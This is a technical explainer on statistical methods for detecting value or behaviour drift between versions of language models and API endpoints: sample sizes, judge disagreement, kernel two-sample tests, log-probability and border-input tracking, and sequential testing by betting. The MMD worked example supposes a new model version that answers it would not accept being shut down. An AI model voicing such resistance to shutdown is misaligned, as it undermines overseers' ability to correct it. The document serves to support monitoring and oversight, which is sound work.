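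Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the variance components directly. Such a model typically expresses the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a term for the AI model's ability and a term for the question's difficulty, with the difficulties treated as draws from a bell curve. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, describes an application to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates similar to the simple averages, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. This added precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

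Two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard show why the components matter for planning. The language models averaged about 83% on both. On "Penguins in a Table", they tended to answer each question consistently but did better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question in "Formal Fallacies", and their accuracy varied less between questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies". To test for drift with a mixed model, an evaluator would add a term for the version and another for how the version's effect varies between questions. The variance of the second term corresponds to $\omega^2$, measured in log-odds.

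### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The formula requires variances that nobody knows in advance. An evaluator can estimate them from a small pilot in which both versions answer each item several times:

1. For each item and version, compute the share $\hat p$ of aligned answers and the answer variance $\hat p(1-\hat p) \times K/(K-1)$. Average the answer variances over the items.
2. Take the difference between the versions' shares on each item, and compute the variance of these differences.
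3. Subtract $\sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B$. The remainder estimates $\omega^2$.

In the worked case with five answers per item, the second step would give about 0.044 and the third would reduce that to 0.020. An evaluator who skipped the subtraction would think she needed at least 384 items, no matter how many times she asked each one, when the true minimum is 175. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question, Wang found that estimates without the correction had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 questions.

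The harder problem is that the update may not exist yet. Sampling the current version twice shows how much its answers vary, but not how unevenly a future update will change them across items. Data from past updates can be used instead, though they can be misleading. In Kaplan's experiments, detecting a 5-point drift on self-interest would have taken fewer than 30 items for Qwen with reasoning on, but between 50 and 140 in the noisier comparisons.

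Pilots also give imprecise estimates of variance. With 40 items and roughly bell-shaped differences, the estimated variance is typically off by 23%, and so is the sample size calculated from it. The estimate is worse when the drift is concentrated in a few items. If an update affects one item in 23, a pilot of 20 items has a 41% chance of including no affected items, in which case its estimate of $\omega^2$ would be close to zero.

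### The design effect of related items

The design effect is the factor by which related questions, such as paraphrases of one item or scenarios built from one template, raise the variance, and therefore the number of questions needed:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that questions from one source have in common. Suppose the developer in the worked case writes six paraphrases of each item and asks each paraphrase once. If all six drift by the same amount, they share 0.02 of a total variance of 0.14, so $\rho$ is 0.14 and the design effect is 1.7. The 1,221 independent questions become about 2,090 paraphrases of 349 items. Miller's formula gives the same 349 items with six answers to a single wording, so for precision a paraphrase is worth no more than a repeat. Paraphrases do protect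 against a result that depends on one particular wording.

Qiu tested how well the design effect predicts the precision of real evaluations. For mathematics problems generated from templates, $\rho$ was 0.74, so increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten would reduce the typical error by only about 2%. For tasks in SWE-bench Verified that came from the same code repository, $\rho$ was just 0.037. Even a small correlation matters when many tasks share a source. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

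The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of sources. Qiu's mathematics baseline used a large share of the available templates, and the formula underestimated the loss from concentrating on fewer templates by 13% to 21%. Correcting for the limited supply reduced the typical error to a few percent.

Qiu also varied the size of the pilot. With six source questions, the errors in the corrected predictions ranged from −38% to +20%. With 15 to 24 questions, most errors fell between −12% and +16%. On SWE-bench, published results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the precision for a typical new system to within about 13%, so a developer who keeps her old test results may not need a separate pilot.

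These figures are for single scores. In a paired test for drift, $\rho$ is usually lower. The largest design effect in Kaplan's comparisons, 3.0 with six paraphrases, implies a $\rho$ of 0.4.

Standard power calculators usually ignore all this. The planning calculation in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) called for 796 answers per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%. The calculation assumed independent answers, and the paper treats it as approximate. The study used 1,000 different prompts for each benchmark subset, and its analysis accounted for repeated answers to the same prompt.

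### A limit set by the judges

The calculations so far have taken the judge's scores as given. Messing measured how much scores depend on the choice of judge by having three AI judges score 141 answers from four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% too small.

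Collecting more data can make 95% intervals less reliable when it all comes from one judge and one prompt. Messing simulated such intervals using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result that particular judge would give.

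Most of this cancels in a drift test, since a strict judge is strict with both versions. Disagreement about the drift itself doesn't cancel, for example when one judge prefers the new version's longer answers. Messing's model leaves out this kind of disagreement, but Anand (2026) measured it in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Nine AI judges scored answers from up to 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge and 30 items, the smallest difference between two systems that would count as significant was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, and with unlimited items it was still 0.40 to 1.09. A test would detect a true difference of this size only 50% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the difference would have to be 43% larger.

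In the worked case, suppose the measured drift varies between judges with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five answers per item and a single judge, the developer would need about 3,000 items instead of 384. She would need 681 items if two judges scored every answer, and 541 if three did. If the standard deviation were 1.1 points, no number of items would be enough with one judge.

Nobody knows how large this disagreement is for two versions of one model. It is probably smaller than in Anand's study, which compared models from 2024 with much newer ones. His panel also included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With 30 items on the benchmark MT-Bench, the full panel needed 25 judges to reach a conventional standard of reliability, while the six current models needed only five. Kaplan rescored his main results with a second AI judge, whose scores also showed no drift in the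 copy trained on 75% harmful advice with reasoning on.

Disagreement between judges doesn't cause false alarms when the model is unchanged. Anand found a false alarm rate of 2.5% when comparing pairs of samples from the same system. The disagreement matters when the model has changed, because one judge's score may then reflect something other than the value in question. On the three public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the score differences between systems.

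Anand's best design for MT-Bench used 30 items and four judges when limited to 120 judge calls, and 108 items and ten judges when limited to 1,080. Having the same judge score an answer twice was never worthwhile. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, showing the judge two answers side by side and asking which was better nearly eliminated the disagreement, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. An evaluator who compares old and new answers this way should show each pair in both orders.

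### Few items, and power by simulation

Miller's formula relies on the bell curve, so it understates how large a drift must be for a small test to detect it. The multiplier of 2.8 should be about 2.9 with 30 items and about 3.3 with eight. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When every answer is aligned, the estimated variance is zero. A model that gives 20 aligned answers out of 20 would therefore get an interval from 100% to 100%, and a sample-size calculation based on this pilot would give a required sample of zero items.

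For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives nearly the same range. A cautious evaluator could plan for the lower end, 84%, where a single answer has a variance of 0.13. Violations rarer than about 1% require other designs, because a test of ordinary size may not contain any.

Simulation avoids most of these approximations, and it works for tests that have no power formula:

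1. Give each item an aligned rate, based on earlier data.
2. Decide how the drift is distributed, for example 3 points on every item or 70 points on a few.
3. Generate random answers from both versions.
4. Run the planned test on them, including any bootstrap or correction.
5. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of runs that report a change is the power.

With 1,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Setting the drift to zero gives the false alarm rate. The drift in step 2 should be the smallest one that would matter to the developer. If she uses the drift she has already observed, the result only restates the p-value.

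*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of AI judges that scored simulated counselling sessions, estimated power with 1,000 simulations from a mixed model. An evaluator can also resample real answers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used earlier data from 60 simulated participants per model, repeatedly drawing between 5 and 60 participants and between 10 and 80 rating trials from each, to see how the standard error shrank with more participants and trials. The researchers had reworded the prompts since collecting that data, and they did not test whether the new wording produced the same amount of noise.

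## How do tests on whole output distributions work?

The tests described so far compare scores assigned to each answer, so they can't detect a change that the scores leave out. An update might make a model curt or evasive while its aligned rate on honesty stays at 90%. An omnibus test checks for any difference between two sets of answers. It needs a measure of how far apart two collections of text are, but it doesn't need a judge.

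### The maximum mean discrepancy

One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2007. It starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that takes two answers and returns a number for how similar they are. If a model hasn't changed, an old answer and a new one should on average be as similar as two old answers or two new ones. In the form given in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), the squared MMD is

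$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from the old version, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new version, and $E$ is the average over an endless supply of answers.

Suppose an evaluator asks each version of a model three times whether it would accept being shut down. Her kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same word.

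| Version | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | yes of course | yes of course | yes I would |
| New | yes I would | no I wouldn't | no I wouldn't |

The three pairs of old answers match at 3, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The three pairs of new answers also average 5/3. The nine pairs of one old and one new answer have 7 matches in total, an average of 7/9. The estimate is therefore

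$$\frac{5}{3} + \frac{5}{3} - 2 \times \frac{7}{9} = \frac{16}{9} \approx 1.78.$$

She never compares an answer with itself, because that would make each version look more uniform than it is. Without these self-comparisons, the estimate averages zero when nothing has changed, and it can be negative.

A permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value. There are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, and four of them give an estimate of 16/9 or more, so the p-value is 0.20. The evaluator can shuffle individual answers because both versions answered the same question, and an unchanged model's answers to one question are interchangeable. With many questions, she compares and shuffles answers only within each question, then averages the results. The p-value then applies to a change on those questions, not on all questions of that kind.

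*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of the MMD that explains its name. The MMD is the largest difference between the two versions' mean scores, across all scoring functions of limited size that the kernel can express. An evaluator who compares aligned rates instead uses one scoring function chosen in advance.

### Energy distance and classifier tests

The energy distance uses distances between answers instead of similarities. It is twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, minus both the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If the distance is the number of positions at which the words differ, the energy distance for the six answers above is again 16/9, because each additional mismatch means one fewer match. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*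 (2012) shows that the two approaches are equivalent for a wide class of distances. The permutation test is the same as for the MMD.

A classifier two-sample test asks whether a computer can learn to tell the versions apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

1. Pool the answers and label each one "old" or "new".
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
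3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

If the versions behave identically, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$ for $n$ test answers, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 answers. A classifier that labels 116 of the 200 correctly (58%) is 2.3 standard errors above chance, for a one-sided p-value of 0.012. Permuting the labels of the test answers also gives a p-value.

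The classifier learns on its own which features of the text matter, and its accuracy is easy to interpret. But *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method is poorly suited to small samples, because the answers used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it.

### The representation decides which changes are visible

A kernel compares representations of the answers, so the test can't detect a difference that the representation leaves out. Suppose the old version answers a two-part question "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time, and the new version answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. The versions never give the same answer, but a kernel that counts matching positions gives an MMD of zero, because "yes" and "no" are equally common at each position in both versions. The same kernel exaggerates other changes. If the new version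 starts every answer with "well", then "well yes of course" doesn't match "yes of course" at any position.

An embedding model avoids the second problem by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator can then use a Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two lists grows. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of lists are identical, which doesn't guarantee that the distributions of texts are identical too. If the embedding model gives "I would report this" and "I would not report this" nearly the same list, the test will need a great many answers to detect a shift from one to the other.

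A judge's score is the coarsest representation. If the kernel multiplies two scores that are 1 for an aligned answer and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the aligned rates. A test with this kernel detects only changes in the aligned rate, so it is a targeted test. Representations that keep more of the text let a test detect more kinds of change, but they also add noise.

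### Model equality testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used the MMD in a two-sample test of whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a reference. Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and customers can see only the answers. A provider might store the weights at lower precision (quantization) to save money, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text traceable. The reference can be the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. Comparing an API with its earlier answers makes this a test for drift.

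In simulations, models continued 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages for up to 50 tokens each at temperature 1. Of several kernels compared on five models, the best counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, its median power against quantized and watermarked versions was 77.4%. A kernel that only checks whether two answers are identical can in principle detect any difference, but 50-token answers almost never repeat, so this kernel's power against the same kinds of change on Llama 3 8B was 4% to 5%.

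The next table gives the power of the best kernel on Llama 3 8B.

| Version compared with the original | Tokens, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 50 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Unchanged (false alarms) | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The test loses power when it compares characters instead of tokens, which it must do when an API returns only text or when the two models divide text into different tokens. Collecting five times as many answers makes up for the loss. Power also varies by model. When it compared tokens from ten answers per prompt, the test detected 8-bit weights every time in Llama 3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B.

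Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. An omnibus test can therefore detect a change with prompts unrelated to the training data, so detecting one gives little idea of what the training was about.

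In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, counting each model from each provider as one endpoint. Because providers commonly run models at 16-bit precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They flagged 11 of the 31, or 35%: all four endpoints from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than \$1.

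The audit may have missed altered models among the 20 other endpoints. It compared answers as characters, with ten answers per prompt and a strict 1% cut-off, and in simulations with these settings it never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. A flagged endpoint can also perform as well as the reference. The test flagged Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B every time on the HumanEval programming problems, yet the endpoint solved 68% of them, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Across pairs of endpoints and reference versions, the size of the MMD explained about 39% of the variance in the gap between their HumanEval accuracies.

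### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities behind it. To detect a change in a token's probability from 60% to 61%, an evaluator would need about 37,500 answers from each version of the model. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and these can show such a change in a few requests if the server's noise is small enough.

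Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities, which fluctuate between identical requests. They repeat the request several times on each occasion, average each token's log-probability, and compute

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

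where $m$ is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ on the two occasions. A permutation test gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, they created TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies were fine-tuned on ordinary chat conversations for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas model equality testing reliably detected removal only when half the weights were gone. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times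 less than a full step did.

#### 37 suspected changes

The researchers then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour, collecting more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, across 29 endpoints. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but it varied widely by provider. Fireworks' 14 endpoints averaged 2.2 a year, and OpenAI's 19 had none.

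Chauvin and colleagues set a deliberately strict threshold for $S$, which is not a p-value, because nobody outside the companies knew when a model had really changed. They compared each 24 hours of data with the next and reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This makes false alarms from ordinary noise unlikely, but their rate is unknown, and the monitoring probably missed many small changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

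The method's main limitation is that it requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned.

### Border-input tracking

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. They used border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

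The reason this works lies in how temperature turns scores into probabilities. If two tokens lead all the others and their scores differ by $g$, the leading token's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

Suppose a tiny update widens the gap by 0.01. The table shows the leading token's probability before and after.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | Tokens 1 apart before the update |
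|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.99% → over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, the update turns an even split into a near certainty if the tokens were tied, and has no visible effect if they were not. For two tokens, the paper's general result reduces to a squared signal-to-noise ratio of

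$$\frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\,p(1-p)$$

per answer, where $\delta$ is the change in the gap. Lowering the temperature increases the first factor. In a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio falls to zero.

Computers store scores with limited precision, so two close scores can round to the same value, even though exact ties should almost never occur. Server load can also change which of two close scores comes out higher, even at temperature 0, as happened with Feynman's birthplace. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. With 2,000 prompts, they found at least one on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints, or 78% when they included models that had to reason before answering.

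They then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check takes only three answers per input. Three identical answers to one input are weak evidence of change, since an unchanged 50–50 split produces them a quarter of the time. But if all five splits are unchanged, the chance of getting three identical answers on every input is about one in a thousand.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. As in the earlier study, the researchers set the threshold by judgement, so the trial gives no false alarm rate.

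### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

The accuracy figures in the next table are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.9 means 90% of the time, comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself, and 0.5 is chance. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The 2026 experiments used nine models instead of five and included smaller changes, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

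| Experiments | Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | \$0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | \$332 |
| 2025 | Model equality testing | 0.67 | \$146 |
| 2026 | Border-input tracking | 0.90 | \$2.20 |
| 2026 | Model equality testing at temperature 0, small budget | 0.61 | about \$2.20 |
| 2026 | Model equality testing at temperature 0, large budget | 0.88 | \$67 |

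The differences in cost are much clearer than some of the differences in accuracy. The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.86 to 0.96) and the algebra questions (0.80 to 0.94) overlap widely. However, the \$0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting the ten samples the benchmark used for each side of a test takes ten hours, while the \$2.20 pays for a full border-input check of 15 requests every hour. An AUC also doesn't give the power at a fixed false alarm rate, which an evaluator would need to plan her monitoring.

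### A rejection shows only that something differs

None of these tests can identify the cause of a difference. Chauvin and colleagues state that log-probability tracking does not distinguish new hardware or software from a new model. One of the 37 changes they suspected was probably only in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Border inputs also depend on more than the model. If a prompt was a border input on one provider's endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model were only 2.4 times those of other prompts. Some of the mismatch comes from sampling each prompt just three times, but differences in hardware and precision probably also contribute.

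*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a change of settings alone triggers such a test. In its test, a model answers five questions 50 times each, choosing from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. For each question, the test compares the frequency of each option with a stored baseline to get a p-value. It then combines the five p-values into one, giving the most weight to the smallest, so one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 yield 0.005. For the four models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether an endpoint was serving the named model or one of 15 others, and it cost at most 5 cents.

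They then kept the model the same and changed its instructions or settings. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, set off the test in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but much more often for some other models. For DeepSeek Flash, an instruction to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format set it off at least 99% of the time. For GPT-6 Sol, every large change set it off every time, including an instruction to prefer the last option on the list. All of these rejections were correct, since the distribution of answers had changed, even though the weights had not.

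An evaluator can keep some harmless differences from causing alarms by including them in the baseline. She can collect baseline samples over several days and from several servers, or accept more than one reference version, as Gao and colleagues did. Either step lowers the test's power to detect other changes.

A result of "no difference" can be misleading too. Tests that use only the first token miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a shift in length. A provider could also recognise an unusual prompt like "x" and send it to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a cheap first check, to run often and to follow up with more thorough tests when it detects a change.

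## How can one keep testing as data arrive without inflating false alarms?

An evaluator might give two versions of a model twenty new items each day, rerun the comparison every evening on all the data collected so far, and stop as soon as the p-value falls to 0.05. Each test on its own has a false alarm rate of 5%, but the rate for the whole procedure is higher because every extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

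In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the false alarm rate. The following figures come from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) and assume normally distributed data and evenly spaced looks.

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
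| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Twenty tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Here the figure is lower, at 25%, because each look reuses all the earlier data. The rate keeps rising with more looks, and someone who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The rate rises more slowly with yes-or-no scores, because a handful of pairs can't produce a p-value as low as 0.05. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reports a rate of 11% after 20 pairs and 23% after 100, with a look after every pair.

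Language model monitoring has the same problem. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried what he calls the industry's default, which reruns a test on a rolling window of recent scores with every new observation. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

### Planned looks

Clinical trials dealt with this by using group-sequential designs, which fix the number of looks in advance and spread the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm across them. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three plans for five evenly spaced looks. Pocock's requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires 0.001 at the first four and 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict early on and ends near 0.04, so a trial that runs to the end loses little power. Later methods, known as alpha-spending functions, allocate the 5% as data accumulate,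 so the looks need not be evenly spaced. All of these suit an evaluator who knows she will collect at most, say, 500 items. If she reaches 500 with a p-value just above the cut-off and decides to collect 200 more, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting needs no plan for when to look or stop. The evaluator bets imaginary money against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

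1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the answers to the next item, fix a bet whose average return is at most 1 if the model has not changed.
3. Put the item to both versions, score the answers and multiply the wealth by the return.
4. Report a change if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise go on for as long as you like.

For example, let $v$ be 1 if an answer violates the intended value and 0 if it doesn't. A simple bet that the new version is worse updates the wealth $W$ after each item by

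$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_t^{\text{new}} - v_t^{\text{old}})\right).$$

| Item | Which version violates | Return | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | New only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Both | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | New only | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Old only | 0.5 | 1.125 |

As in McNemar's test, only disagreements count. If the model has not changed, disagreements are equally likely to go either way, so each one is equally likely to multiply the bettor's money by 1.5 or 0.5. The average of these is 1, so her expected profit is zero, although she can still make money by luck.

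The threshold of 20 comes from a result Jean Ville published in 1939. If many bettors play against an unchanged model and each quits on reaching 20, their average wealth stays at 1 because the game is fair. If more than 5% of them had quit with 20 or more, they alone would raise the average above 1. So at most 5% ever reach 20, however long they play and however often they look. In general, by Ville's inequality, such a bettor's wealth has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$, so a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 100.

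The wealth when testing stops is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. According to ERCIM News, the "e" stands for both evidence and expectation. A running record of wealth is called an e-process if the wealth is an e-value no matter when testing stops.

### How soon the alarm comes

Suppose that only the new version violates on 10% of items and only the old one on 2%. Wealth multiplies, so its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. The average gain per item is

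$$0.10 \ln 1.5 + 0.02 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.0267.$$

Reaching the alarm threshold of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ takes roughly 110 items, with a standard deviation of about 60 items across runs. The quickest possible alarm takes eight items on which only the new version violates, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$ is the first power of 1.5 above 20.

The half in the formula is the share of her wealth that the evaluator stakes. The best share, called the Kelly bet, maximizes the average growth in log wealth. Here it is two thirds, which shortens the wait for an alarm to 103 items. Betting too much is worse than betting too little. A share of one tenth would take about 400 items, but with a share above about 0.97 her wealth would shrink over time, even though the new version is five times as likely as the old to be the only one to violate. If the drift is small, even a moderate bet can be too large. With rates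 of 6% and 4%, always staking half would lose wealth over time. The Kelly bet would then be one fifth, and an alarm would take about 1,500 items.

Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the bet has to be learned from the items already seen. One way is to stake the share that would have earned the most so far. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, point out a weakness of this rule in tests that also learn what to look for in the answers. Such a test gets better at telling the versions apart, so its early returns understate what it can now earn. Their method leaves out each past observation in turn, retrains the test on the rest and checks how well it would have done on the one left out. With an added safeguard against overly aggressive early bets, the method outperformed earlier strategies on a variety of problems.

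*Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) analyses an option that requires no tuning. The evaluator spreads her initial wealth evenly over all shares from 0 to 1 and lets each part grow on its own. Even in the worst case, after $n$ items she has at least $1/(n+1)$ of what the best single share would have earned. In the example above, this would delay the alarm only from 103 items to about 130.

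Ramdas also shows that other bets can increase wealth faster. In a test like the one above, wealth can at most double with each pair of answers, while bets that multiply a separate factor for each answer can quadruple it. But their guarantee assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent. A bet on the difference between the answers requires only that swapping the versions would not matter if nothing had changed, so it is safer when both versions answer the same item.

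### The price of stopping at any time

With the sample size fixed in advance, a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level would need about 110 items to detect the drift in the example 80% of the time. The betting test with a stake of one half needs roughly 150 items for the same power, but it can stop sooner when the drift is larger. If the new version violated and the old one did not on 20% of items, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 45 items, while the fixed test would still need all 110.

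The simple bet also gains wealth only when the new version gets worse. An evaluator who also wants to detect improvements can put half her initial wealth on each direction, which delays the alarm by about 26 items. The disadvantage is greater for very small changes. Ramdas considers changes that shrink as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps the power of a fixed-size test constant at a moderate level. The power of his betting test, which has to learn the distributions as data arrive, falls towards zero.

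A less obvious drawback is that a long period without change delays later alarms. During such a period, the average wealth of all possible bettors stays at 1, but a few lucky ones hold most of it, and the typical bettor's wealth shrinks toward zero. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) call this null bankruptcy. If each version violates on 6% of items where the other does not, a bettor who always stakes half will typically have about 0.03 left after 200 items. If the drift from the example began then, an alarm would take about 240 more items instead of 110.

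A developer who updates a model every few hours will get steady false alarms if she tests each release separately. She could instead compare every release with the same original version and carry the wealth over between releases, so that the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole series. But most of the wealth may be gone by the time a release changes the model's values. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new bet at every moment when a change might have begun, though they limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

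### A learned bet with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to language models. For each prompt, their test collects an answer from the baseline model and one from the current model, and a scoring function rates both between 0 and 1. With $b$ for the baseline's score and $b'$ for the current model's, the return is

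$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −½ and ½. After each batch of prompts, the network is trained on all the scores so far to maximize the returns, and the updated network is used for the next bet. Because the network can give any range of scores a high or low value, the test can detect a change that doesn't affect the average, such as when very toxic and very mild answers both become more common.

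Dividing by $e^\epsilon$ makes the test tolerate small changes. Almost any update changes a model slightly, and without this tolerance, a test with unlimited data would eventually detect even a trivial change. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any network $\phi$ of the chosen kind can produce. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$. That is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the average return is at most 1 and Ville's inequality still applies.

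The same method works for the simple bet. Suppose the evaluator accepts a rise of 2 percentage points in the violation rate. With a stake of one half, that rise gives an average return of 1.01, so she divides every return by $e^{0.01}$. The average gain in the example falls from 0.0267 to 0.0167 per item, and the alarm comes after about 180 items instead of 110.

#### Toxicity and translation

In the main experiments, models continued prompts designed to elicit toxic text, and a commercial classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity. They compared translations by Llama models and the multilingual Aya models, using a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. All tests used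 a 5% false alarm rate.

| Comparison | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Prompts per run | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
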